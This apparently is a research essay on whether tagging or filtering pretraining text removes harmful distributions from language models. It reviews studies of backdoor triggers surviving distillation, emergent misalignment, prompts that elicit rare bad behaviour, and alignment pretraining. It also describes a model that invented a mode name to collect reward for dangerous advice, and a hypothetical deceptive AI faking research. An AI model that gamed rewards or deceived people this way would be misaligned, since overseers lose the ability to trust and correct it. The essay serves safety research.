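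The model may also learn the mistakes people make. Kang and colleagues report that pretrained models reproduce many typical human errors, including false facts and faulty problem-solving methods, though usually less often than people make them. A mathematics forum contains many such errors even if it never mentions human psychology. A model surely learns much more about people, and more directly, from text about them. Still, a tag for "not about humans" selects a human author who is discussing something else, not a non-human author or one who knows little about humans.

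Selecting a truly ignorant author is difficult. Kang and colleagues found that models struggle to "unknow" things when they play someone with less education or experience, so the simulated author tends to know more than he should.

### Objections from within the simulator view

One objection is that no author exists until a program samples text. Shanahan and colleagues write that simulacra "only come into being when the simulator is run". According to *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024), however, all possible simulacra "already exist in the simulator", and a prompt merely favours some of them.

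Shanahan and colleagues illustrate their position with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the questions consistently and finally names the object. If the user asks it to generate the last answer again, it may name a different object that fits the same answers, because it had never settled on one. In the same way, no particular character exists in the weights before a conversation starts.

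But the weights determine which objects can come up. A chatbot whose model was trained without the word "aardvark" or any information about the animal would be very unlikely to name one as its object. The disagreement is over whether to use the word "exist" for encoded authors or only for active ones. A developer who worries about flagged text has the same problem on either usage, because the program could generate that text if someone set the tag.

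A related objection is that role-play needs nobody behind the role. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot's behaviour is "role-play all the way down", so the threats or abuse that users provoke from it do not reveal its real nature. In their view, the pretrained model can support disagreeable characters because its training text records both good and bad human behaviour, but it has no authentic voice or agenda of its own.

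This is a good argument against resident authors, and it assumes that encoded ones exist. It doesn't show that encoded authors are harmless. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while playing a part, and that a user who lost money to it would take little comfort in knowing it was only acting.

Other critics doubt that language models literally simulate authors. Bereska and Gavves state the strong version of the claim, that a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the causal processes that produced it, perhaps including human thought. The critics reply that prediction often requires something else. Suppose a web page lists a scrambled code followed by the password that produced it. The page's author started with the password and could easily compute the code. A model that reads the page in order has to work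 out the password from the code, which is practically impossible, and imitating the author wouldn't help. Current models also know more than any single person, so simulating one writer couldn't account for everything they produce.

These points count against the strong claim, but Janus's analogy doesn't require it. The rule extends a text one token at a time, possibly by methods quite unlike the writer's. The method matters little to the argument about tags, because a model that gives abusive sentences the right probabilities in the right places can generate them, whether it has a working model of anger or only many habits of phrasing. The method does affect how well that ability generalizes to new situations. Habits of phrasing may be enough to continue an insult, but predicting how a particular reader will take it probably requires some model of the reader.

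### After post-training

The most serious objection to the simulator view is that it describes pretrained models, which few people use. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how reinforcement learning affects their metaphor. If post-training replaces the predictor with something else, the model might no longer contain the simulated authors behind the tags.

Post-training changes the distribution. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, assistant versions of the models matched human text much less well than the pretrained versions did, and gave more uniform answers. Their own sentences were also highly predictable to them, and human sentences much less so. For the pretrained models, human sentences were about as predictable as their own.

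Marks and colleagues report a stranger effect, in which an assistant's preferences influenced its predictions about the world. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user announces a coin toss. If it lands heads, the user will ask for help with a problem about dice, and if tails, for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message, not reply to it. A pure predictor should treat the two outcomes as about equally likely, and across 50 variants of the message the pretrained version typically did. The finished assistant continued this particular message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

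On the other hand, post-training leaves much of the predictor intact. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a fragment of a programming notebook and completed the file instead of writing a poem. They also cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that fewer than 1% of a post-trained model's internal features were specific to it. Marks and colleagues think that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On a stronger version of this idea, each training example is evidence about the author. Training the model to answer request $x$ with $y$ gives more weight to the kinds of author who would write $y$ and less to the others. They consider this version too strong, partly because of the coin toss.

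The OpenAI work on GPT-4o supports the milder version. The researchers fine-tuned the model on wrong answers in one narrow subject. After training on bad car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on wrong answers increased the activity of the feature that responds to quotations from dubious characters more than training on correct answers did. When the researchers increased the feature's activity in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. Reducing it in the fine-tuned models made them behave better, and almost eliminated misalignment in one trained to write insecure code.

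Fine-tuning on car repairs can't have taught the model how villains talk, so the weights must already have encoded that, and the feature shows roughly where. Reversing the change was just as easy, since 120 examples of secure code brought the insecure-code model's rate of misaligned answers down to zero. Those examples probably selected a different character rather than erasing what the model had learned from all its pretraining text.

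If post-training selects among characters from pretraining, the pretraining text should affect which character it finds. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They wrote 4,174 questions, each of which puts an AI system in a difficult situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. One model saw ordinary web text, and another saw the same text without most of its discussion of AI. Two more saw the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either well or badly. For some of the questions, those documents described similar situations. The remaining questions came from a textbook, and no synthetic documents matched them. The percentages show how often each model, before post-training, chose the misaligned action:

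| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI deleted | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than deleting bad ones. The best-behaved model was also trained on all the ordinary web text about malicious machines, so it could have learned how they act. The best explanation for its low scores is that the new documents changed the behavior it predicts for an AI assistant. In Kang and colleagues' formula, these documents changed the weights $p(z \mid h)$ that follow an opening such as "You are an AI assistant", and there is no reason to think they removed any of the other states.

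Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. The gap between the extremes narrowed but remained. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model that had seen extra misaligned examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

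A larger test gave weaker results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, without safety training.

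On the multiple-choice questions of Tice and colleagues, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. The harm from the misaligned documents tended to disappear during the reasoning training. In more realistic conversations, the two models given documents did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the one given none. In agentic tests, such as coding tasks the models could pass only by cheating, all three had about the same average score.

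OpenAI used only about 340 million tokens of these documents, late in training, whereas Tice and colleagues used more than 5 billion from the start. OpenAI's results therefore don't rule out a lasting effect of pretraining text on an assistant's character. But they are the better guide to how current reasoning models behave, and they suggest that long reinforcement learning can largely override a default character set by a few stories.

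Both studies measured which author a model adopts when the prompt merely casts it as an assistant or gives it a task. That default can change while the weights still encode the alternatives, so neither study shows that a model lost an author. For a developer who relies on tags, the greater uncertainty is whether a tag still works after post-training. Marks and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject when continuing a document that opens as instructions for making anthrax, even outside a conversation. A model with this kind of training might also write clean text under the flagged tag. Anyone who tested it only by setting the tag would then conclude that the author was gone, when post-training might only have stopped the tag from eliciting its distribution.

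## Selecting a distribution and removing it

A model may still be able to simulate the flagged distribution after it stops responding to the flagged tag, so a tester needs a definition of removal that doesn't depend on what the model writes under one prompt.

### Definitions and a test

An operation *selects* a distribution if it changes the model's input or the program that samples tokens, but not the weights. An operation *removes* a distribution if it leaves the model without the information needed to generate from it. The definition of removal is hard to apply directly because nobody can inspect a network's weights and list the information they contain.

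Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, test for removal by comparing the treated model with an "oracle", a model trained on the same data minus all the unwanted material. They fine-tune both on the unwanted material and record how quickly each one learns it. If the treated model learns no faster than the oracle, its weights gave it no advantage, and the operation counts as removal. If it learns much faster, the operation only *suppressed* the ability, changing what the model writes but leaving the information in the weights.

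This test measures removal against perfect filtering, so it does not count whatever the oracle learned from the remaining text. A model can pick up rudeness from clean text, for example, so passing the test means that the developer has done as well as filtering would have, but may not have removed the rudeness completely.

### Six operations compared

| Operation | What it changes | What happens to the flagged distribution | Result |
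|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the clean tag | One token of the input | Stays in the weights | Selection |
| Setting the flagged tag's probability to zero | The program that draws tokens | Stays in the weights | Selection |
| Deleting the flagged tag's embedding | The numbers that represent one token | Stays in all the other weights | Very weak suppression |
| Fine-tuning on clean text | Potentially all the weights, usually by a little | Mostly stays, but may be harder to reach | Suppression |
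| Distilling the clean mode into a new model | All the weights, from a random start | Passes on only what shows in the clean output | Close to removal |
| Filtering before training | The text that the weights learn from | Forms only from missed documents and from what clean text implies | Removal, if the classifier is good and clean text gives little away |

A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. In the smallest GPT-2, the size Korbak and colleagues trained, this list makes up 768 of the 124 million weights, or about one in 160,000. Deleting the embedding of the tag for flagged text removes the shortest way to request such text, but it leaves the rest of the network, which turned those 768 numbers into different predictions, unchanged.

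Fine-tuning on clean text may do very little to remove the flagged distribution. If the developer puts the clean tag before each text, and the model already matches the clean distribution under that tag, the loss on this text is already at its minimum, so training doesn't move the weights in any consistent direction. If the developer instead puts the flagged tag before clean text, the weights do move, because the model has to learn a new meaning for the tag, but it can do that without forgetting what the tag used to stand for.

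### How a selection comes undone

Anyone who can put the flagged tag into the input can reverse a selection at once. A company that runs the model on its own servers can prevent this by stripping the tag from user input, but a company that publishes the weights cannot. Deleting the tag's embedding before release would only help a little, because the rest of a prompt can elicit the same distribution and anyone who has the weights can train them further.

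Bayesian inference is the easiest way to understand how context selects a distribution. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses it to explain how a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In this account, each training document has a hidden "concept", such as the format of a short biography, which the model must infer to predict the text well. The model's prediction averages over the possible concepts, as it averages over writers' states in the formula of Kang and colleagues. A concept can also be a kind of author.

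Suppose that 0.1% of clean-tagged text comes from a flagged kind of author, someone who often writes abuse but whose text the classifier passed on these occasions. Suppose also that each sentence of a prompt is ten times likelier to come from that kind of author than from anyone else. The odds start at 1 to 999, and each sentence multiplies them by ten:

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds | Probability of the flagged kind of author |
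|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10 to 999 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 to 999 | 9% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 999 | 91% |

Three sentences bring the odds to about even. If the author were ten times rarer, it would take four. The clean tag does help. If the same authors write 10% of the whole corpus, the tag has cut their odds from 1:9 to 1:999, a reduction that about two sentences of evidence would offset.

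Repeating the tag can also reduce unwanted sentences after the model has inferred the author, by an amount that depends on how many the classifier missed. Suppose 40% of this author's sentences are unwanted and the classifier misses one in ten of those. Then 4 of every 64 clean-tagged sentences by this author are unwanted, so a model that is certain of the author but has a clean tag before each new sentence should write an unwanted one about 6% of the time. If the later sentences carry no tag, as in the toxicity experiment of Korbak and colleagues, the rate returns to about 40%.

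Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for an artificial setting. They assume that each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a system that moves between hidden states and emits a token from each, and that the concept sets its transition probabilities. They also assume that the language model fits the training distribution exactly. The prompt is a string of independent examples of one of the training concepts. Joining examples this way makes an unnatural document, so the proof also requires each example to provide more evidence about the concept than the joins obscure. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the weight of every other concept shrinks like $e^{nr}$ for some negative $r$, and the model's top answer becomes the best possible one for the prompt's concept. In the example above, $r$ is $-\ln 10$, or about $-2.3$ per sentence.

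Xie and colleagues also trained small models on synthetic documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When the prompts came from five new concepts, the models failed regardless of the number of examples. Removing a distribution should have this effect, because evidence can raise a small prior but not a prior of zero. I would not expect the result to hold as cleanly for large models, which generalise far better, and Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle a new concept that recombines familiar parts.

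Real models are only roughly Bayesian. Even in these small experiments, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which means, roughly, that a learner's forecasts shouldn't drift on average as it reads its own samples. But the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes work in which transformers closely mimicked a Bayesian predictor. The sentence counts above are therefore a guide to how fast context can work, not predictions for any particular model.

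### Behaviours with a nonzero probability

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the same arithmetic into a theorem about bad behaviour. They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and write the model's distribution as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

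The theorem has three assumptions:

- The weight $\alpha$ of the ill-behaved part is above zero.
- The average score of the next sentence under $P_-$ is at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. However many sentences of $P_-$ have gone before, the next one carries on average more than $\beta$ nats of evidence for $P_-$ over $P_+$.

The conclusion is that for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, with a length in sentences of

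$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = \ln 10$, the first term is three sentences, as in the example. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 adds another 1.6 sentences. Because the length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, making a behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only three sentences at this value of $\beta$.

Further theorems cover some common defences. A fixed prefix that encourages good behaviour, the closest equivalent to a clean tag, lengthens the required prompt roughly in proportion to its own length. Generating $n$ answers and keeping the best adds $\ln n / \beta$ to the required length, or two sentences for a hundred answers in the example. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for $P_+$, so the user has to supply enough text to outweigh them.

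Wolf and colleagues then estimated these quantities for models in the Llama family. Plausible values of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ ran from 18 to 30, which puts the prior weight of the bad behaviour below one in 60 million, so low that ordinary testing would never find it. Yet for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and one such behaviour, they estimated $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$ at about three sentences, and the model's behaviour changed after roughly that much text. A standard aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The estimates are rough because nobody can extract $P_-$ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly instead.

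People often summarise the theorem as saying that a prompt can bring out any behaviour with a nonzero probability. That is too strong. A language model gives *every* string of tokens some probability, including a model trained on perfectly filtered text. The theorem needs a mixture, and a mixture requires $P(s) \ge \alpha P_-(s)$ for every text $s$, however long. In logarithms:

$$\ln P_-(s) - \ln P(s) \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

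The left side is the model's extra loss on $s$ compared with a model of the bad behaviour alone. With $\alpha = 0.001$, this total loss is at most 6.9 nats. If filtering leaves a model worse at predicting flagged text by 0.1 nats per token, its extra loss passes that limit after about 70 tokens. If the gap persists indefinitely, no positive $\alpha$ satisfies the inequality. A model trained on tagged text lacks this protection because it learned the flagged distribution and only needs to infer that that distribution applies.

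Real models also depart from the theorem's assumptions about the two parts. The theorem assumes that the ill-behaved part behaves badly after any prompt, but few authors are that consistent. It also assumes that the well-behaved part always assigns low probability to bad text, but clean text contains many scenes in which someone is abusive for a page and then gets a warning from a moderator. A model that has learned such scenes can predict the moderator after a page of abuse, so each further bad sentence may be very little evidence for the ill-behaved part. Chat formats weaken the inference too, because they mark which words are the user's, and a model may learn that a user's insults reveal little about the assistant. The theorem also covers only the next sentence from a model with frozen weights and no separate program screening its output. These departures make the bound's numerical value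 unreliable for deployed systems, but its dependence on $\ln(1/\alpha)$ still explains why lowering the ill-behaved part's probability is a weak substitute for removing it.

### Safety from the choice of conditions

Some researchers have tried to rely on selection alone. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest attempt. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a set of "cameras" will show. The cameras are the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. A developer who wants useful research would look for conditions under which the most likely author is a careful human researcher, and have the model predict what that person writes.

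Hubinger and colleagues suggest marking training text with its date and web address, so that a developer can ask for a page from a reliable site rather than a parody of one. They would insert these tags at random points in the text, so that the developer could also find out what date and source the model infers for any passage. But they stress that the model conditions only on having observed the tag with the text, and tags can be wrong or forged. A model given a clean tag therefore predicts text the classifier passed, including text by anyone clever enough to fool the classifier.

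Their main worry is that the model may end up predicting text by a malign AI. The better the text a developer asks for, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. For example, an exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by exceptional humans in 1990, but by a computer in 2022. If a developer asks for a complete solution to a very hard research problem, dated next year, the most likely author may be a deceptive AI that wants people to adopt its "solution". This can be dangerous even if the model isn't very capable, just as it would be dangerous to take advice from a person trying their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write.

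More careful conditions help only up to a point. Let $r$ be the probability that the condition comes about honestly, and $m$ the probability that a malign superintelligence already exists and would fake it. The probability that the text comes from the malign AI is then

$$\frac{m}{m + r}$$

If $m$ is one in a million, a condition with an honest probability $r$ of one in a thousand is fairly safe, with a risk of about 0.1%. If $r$ is also one in a million, the risk is 50%. Each safeguard a developer adds to the condition makes $r$ smaller but leaves $m$ about the same, because an AI that can fake one observation can presumably fake another.

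Hubinger and colleagues consider many remedies, including conditioning on events that would have slowed AI development, training only on text from the past, and filtering. If developers deleted all AI-written text, the model might learn that its data never includes any. The researchers doubt that this would be enough, because a single missed document would contradict this, and a malign AI could get people to write what it wants. The model could also predict a malign superintelligence without having read anything by one, as long as it knew that one could exist. This limits filtering as well as tagging, since deleting an author's text doesn't remove an author whom the model can infer from the remaining text.

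Their last suggestion is to ask only for what humans could plausibly have written. All of this assumes that the model is a predictor, and they are unsure how well that describes models after reinforcement learning. But they conclude that even if the model is a predictor, which is the best case for selection, conditions alone can't safely elicit work beyond what any human society could produce.

### Distilling the clean mode

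A developer who has already trained a model on flagged text, and now wants to remove what it learned from that text, can start again with new weights through distillation. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Lee and colleagues tested whether this removes what the teacher only suppresses.

They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the unwanted ability. Their oracle was trained only on the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's probabilities on both languages until the two models almost perfectly agreed. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean, but when they fine-tuned it on Korean text, it learned much faster than the oracle did. A student that copied the same oracle from random weights was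 about as slow as the oracle, so the two copies differed in what their weights held even though they behaved alike. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the unwanted ability was multiplication and division.

Developers rarely have an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues also tried teachers that standard unlearning methods had made worse at the unwanted task. Students distilled from these teachers relearned the task much more slowly than the teachers did, and sometimes nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation worked less well when the teacher had kept more of the unwanted ability and lost more of its other abilities.

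Distilling into a new network takes about as much compute as training one, so Lee and colleagues tried a compromise that damages the teacher's weights with noise and then repairs them by distillation. At its strongest setting, this matched the robustness of filtering with 60–80% of the compute. In a more realistic test on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method slowed relearning of weapons-related knowledge but also lowered general knowledge scores by about 5%, which they attributed to too little training. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns of a related problem: a student can match its teacher's headline score and still lose other abilities that made the teacher reliable.

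A conditionally trained model would be a convenient teacher for distillation because it already writes clean text under the clean tag. But a student distilled from it on flagged documents could still learn the flagged distribution. Lee and colleagues didn't test such a teacher. They distilled on ordinary pretraining text, including the unwanted parts, which was safe because their teachers predicted those parts badly. A tagged model may predict them well even under the clean tag, because it can infer the author from the first few sentences, and the student would then learn to copy those predictions.

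The safer course is to train the student on text that the teacher writes under the clean tag. If the teacher were at the minimum of its loss, this text would have the same distribution as the clean part of the corpus, and the student would learn what it would have learned from the filtered corpus, including whatever the classifier missed. Distilling the clean mode therefore lets a developer filter after training the tagged model, keeping that model in-house and publishing a version without the flagged distribution.

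The closest test of this idea used backdoors. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, which works much like a flagged tag, and to behave normally otherwise. The teachers refused at least 99% of triggered requests. Students then learned from the teachers' answers to ordinary requests. Students trained on the sampled text alone refused 1.1% of triggered requests on average, hardly more than before this training. Those trained to match the teacher's full probabilities for each token refused 57.5% on average, and 85.5% in the worst case.

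Those figures are for the trigger that transferred best, which consisted of common words such as "name" and "many". A special token that never occurs in the student's data might transfer less. Even so, a developer who wants to remove a distribution should use sampled text and keep the flagged tag out of the prompts. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), a student can learn a trigger from a compromised teacher when the distillation data contains it.

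General knowledge passed from teacher to student much more easily than triggers did. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on a school science test and had them generate strings of numbers. A small student trained only on those numbers improved from 50.0% to 56.3% on held-out questions from the test. Its score fell to 47.4% when the numbers came from a teacher that had not trained on the test. They attribute the easier transfer to the fact that broad knowledge shifts a teacher's predictions slightly almost everywhere, while a trigger changes them only where it appears.

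This may be related to subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait, such as a fondness for owls, from unrelated data. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, describe the effect in students that share their teacher's base parameters. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it doesn't appear when teacher and student start from different models, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it, in its title, to a common fine-tuning shortcut. A student with random starting weights should be unaffected on any of these accounts. But the small student in the science experiment improved even though it was a different network from the same family as its teacher.

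Distillation therefore seems better suited to removing a manner of writing than to removing knowledge. Insults that a teacher writes only under the flagged tag will mostly be missing from its clean text. But what the teacher has learned about people from flagged text can affect how it explains, persuades and tells stories under any tag, and a student that imitates those explanations and stories can acquire that knowledge too.

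## Experiments with tagged and filtered models

The most direct test of the argument would be to train a model on tagged text, set the flagged tag and see what the model writes. Few experiments do this. Developers want clean text, so they usually set the clean tag, or leave the flagged one out, and measure how much unwanted text the model still writes. That shows how well selection works, but to find out what remains in the weights, researchers have to set the flagged tag, write hostile prompts or train the model further.

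### Text without the flagged tag

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 short samples from each of their small models and used Detoxify to estimate the probability that each sample was toxic. The average was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditionally trained model when given the good tag, nearly thirteen times lower. Filtering ranked first or second at keeping out unwanted text on all three tasks, and it beat conditional training on code style. With both methods, the scores were still falling when training ended.

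These results show that the model learned the clean distribution well enough to write from it, which supports half of the second premise. A low score under the good tag can't support the other half, that the model also learned the flagged distribution, because a filtered model scores about as well after seeing far less flagged text.

General ability is better evidence. Korbak and colleagues measured it by how well each model predicted text written by GPT-3, a much larger model. In the personal-information and code experiments, filtering reduced this ability more than any other training method did. That fits the first premise, since a conditionally trained model should learn something useful from the flagged documents that a filter deletes. But the filtered model also saw the remaining documents more than once, which may explain part of its loss. Differences were small on GLUE, a set of language-understanding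 tasks. The conditionally trained model averaged 72.5 and the filtered one 71.4 in the personal-information experiment, and 71.4 and 71.0 in the toxicity experiment.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested a related idea on a model about a thousand times larger, the 120-billion-parameter base version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and gave it a meaning through midtraining, rather than tagging the pretraining text. About 300 million tokens of synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly in a "quarantine" mode, marked by the token, and explained that outside this mode the same systems behave well. In one document, a user with jaw pain and a heavy left arm asks what to do. The AI system recommends rest and ibuprofen, and a researcher's note adds that outside the mode it would have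 told the user to call for emergency help.

After ordinary chat training, which never mentioned the token, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives risky medical, financial or sporting advice. Such fine-tuning tends to make a model misaligned in general, as in the earlier example of car maintenance and bank robbery. Every conversation began with a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the user's first message) containing the token. The researchers hoped that the model would treat the bad advice as part of the mode and behave well when the token was absent.

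It largely did. When the system prompt left out the token, the model gave misaligned answers to new questions about health, money and sport 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model with the same fine-tuning and system prompts but no special documents. On six other tests, which included questions about the model's goals and requests for forbidden help, the average rates were 17% and 41%.

Documents that weren't about unsafe behaviour produced part of this effect. O'Brien and colleagues wrote other sets in which the mode made the AI system mention baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or had no effect. On average, these sets lowered the two rates by about 9 and 13 points. Learning only that the token marks a special context seems to help a model keep what it learns there separate, though documents about unsafe behaviour helped more.

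The method was also fragile. It didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. On a 550-billion-parameter one, it reduced misalignment in the six other tests but barely changed the rate of risky advice. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned their settings only for the 120-billion-parameter model. Adding documents beyond 300 million tokens worsened the results, and with 1.8 billion tokens the rates rose to 0.38 and 0.26. One possible reason is that models learn conditional statements poorly from documents. With enough examples of badly behaved AI systems, the behaviour may become more prominent than the condition attached to it.

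Inoculation prompting, a simpler method, led to less risky advice than any of the token methods and about the same rate of misalignment on the other tests. During fine-tuning, the system prompt describes the model in plain English as an assistant that gives dangerous advice, and developers remove this prompt afterwards. An ordinary sentence can therefore serve as a tag in place of a special token, and a capable model has already learned what the sentence means.

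### Text with the flagged tag

Korbak and colleagues report no samples drawn under the bad tag. Even their tests with hostile prompts begin with the good tag and set the probability of the bad one to zero. A sentence received the bad tag if Detoxify's estimate of its toxicity exceeded 0.00056, well below the ordinary model's average of 0.0141. Much of the text with the bad tag was therefore probably harmless, and samples drawn under that tag would probably have been milder than its name suggests. The best early evidence for the second premise comes from other work, such as the angry reviews that CTRL wrote when given a low rating, and GeDi's use of a toxic code to recognise toxic text.

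When O'Brien and colleagues put the quarantine token back into the system prompt, misalignment rose sharply, to roughly the level of the comparison model under the same prompt. They conclude that their method doesn't remove the risky-advice behaviour, which the token can still trigger. On a multiple-choice personality test, the model scored low on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy without the token, but near the top of the scale on all three with it. The token also made the model less agreeable and less conscientious.

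This is the clearest support so far for the argument as a whole. With the same weights, the model wrote as two very different authors depending only on the input. Models trained on documents about baking or the bridge became about as misaligned under the token as those trained on documents about unsafe AI systems. They all had the same fine-tuning, in which the token accompanied every piece of bad advice, and O'Brien and colleagues infer that this stage tied the behaviour to the token. The first premise predicts such a link regardless of how other documents describe the tag.

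The result has two limits. The model learned the behaviour from brief fine-tuning on one kind of text, rather than from billions of flagged words scattered through its pretraining data. The tests also measured how often the model misbehaved, not how closely its answers matched the distribution of the training conversations. A model could give bad advice at the right rate and still miss much of the variety in how people give it.

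O'Brien and colleagues also found that the token controlled only part of what the model learned from the data tagged with it. They made versions of the fine-tuning data in which the bad advice was in German, in Shakespearean English, in capital letters or in verse. The styles appeared in the model's answers almost as often without the token as with it, but the bad advice mostly appeared only with it. The researchers wanted this, because they hoped to keep the harmless properties of the data. But it suggests that the model does not keep tagged distributions fully separate. Every conversation in this data included the token, so the fine-tuning loss did not determine how the model should answer without it, and its behaviour then depended on how it generalised.

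A developer therefore can't assume that what a model learns under a flagged tag will appear only under that tag. Here the useful part spread and the harmful part mostly didn't, but only because the researchers had prepared the model to treat the two differently. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the styles were probably familiar from pretraining, so fine-tuning may only have selected them. They didn't test whether a new skill would spread too.

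It also matters whether the model learns to predict its tags or only to read them. O'Brien and colleagues normally left the token out of the loss. When they included it, the model misbehaved markedly more often without the token, and they could not explain why. Maini and colleagues' decoding method requires including the tags in the loss.

### Prompts that get past the tag

If a model has learned the flagged distribution, some prompts should be able to make it produce flagged text without the flagged tag. Korbak and colleagues searched for such prompts automatically by having InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, write sentences that might draw an offensive reply, a personal detail or badly written code. They scored each prompt on 512 replies and showed InstructGPT the more successful prompts as examples for the next round. They ran this ten-round search ten times for each model and task.

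Conditional training and filtering were the most robust methods overall. On toxicity and personal information, the conditionally trained model's average score after ten rounds was up to an order of magnitude better than the ordinary model's. But scores got worse with each round for every method, with no clear sign of levelling off. Since filtered models also got worse, this trend alone doesn't show that the conditionally trained model had kept something that filtering would have removed.

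The single most successful prompts are more informative:

| Task | Best prompt's score, ordinary model | Best prompt's score, conditionally trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (probability) | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information (items per character) | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Code style (violations per character) | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The good tag protected the model well against insults. The most effective prompt against it was "You're so stupid, you", and most replies were still inoffensive. But on the other two tasks, personal information and code, the worst case was worse with conditional training than without it. The most successful prompt for personal information was a list of five email addresses, which led the model to write roughly one address after another, at about one item every 17 characters. As expected of evidence in a prompt, five addresses make a sixth the obvious continuation,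 and a good tag before the list does little to change that. The detector counts invented addresses as well as real ones, so the score doesn't show that the model had memorised anyone's details. The code figures need more caution, because they include violations in the prompt itself.

O'Brien and colleagues tried a much gentler approach. They replaced the token with an ordinary word, in system prompts such as "You are an AI assistant in sandbox mode." The first row of this table gives the comparison model's rates, and the others are for the model midtrained on all the unsafe topics:

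| Model and system prompt | Risky advice | Six other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model, plain prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Midtrained model, plain prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Midtrained model, "sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Midtrained model, "simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Midtrained model, "quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

One word in the prompt undid most of the benefit, and "quarantine" undid all of it for risky advice. Before the fine-tuning on bad advice, all the prompts had given the same rates, 0.00 and 0.02, so the words did not cause misbehaviour by themselves but gave access to what the model had learned under the token. The researchers had instructed the program that wrote the documents never to use the English word "quarantine" for the mode, so the link can't simply come from documents that used it. The model may have responded partly to the phrasing, since many of the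 fine-tuning prompts also described it as being in some kind of mode.

A related experiment used reinforcement learning to reward dangerous advice given under the token. With the documents that covered several kinds of unsafe behaviour, the model behaved well without the token in every run, whereas inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But the model, which had never learned to write the token, sometimes worked around its absence by announcing an invented mode, such as "elcome mode", before giving bad advice. The researchers had to stop rewarding such answers so that the experiment would measure only the token's effect.

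This matters for developers who set the probability of a flagged tag to zero. That blocks only the tag itself, and the model can still describe the same context in other words, which then become part of its input. I don't know of evidence that a conditionally trained model does this in ordinary use. These models had an unusual incentive to do it because training rewarded them for dangerous answers.

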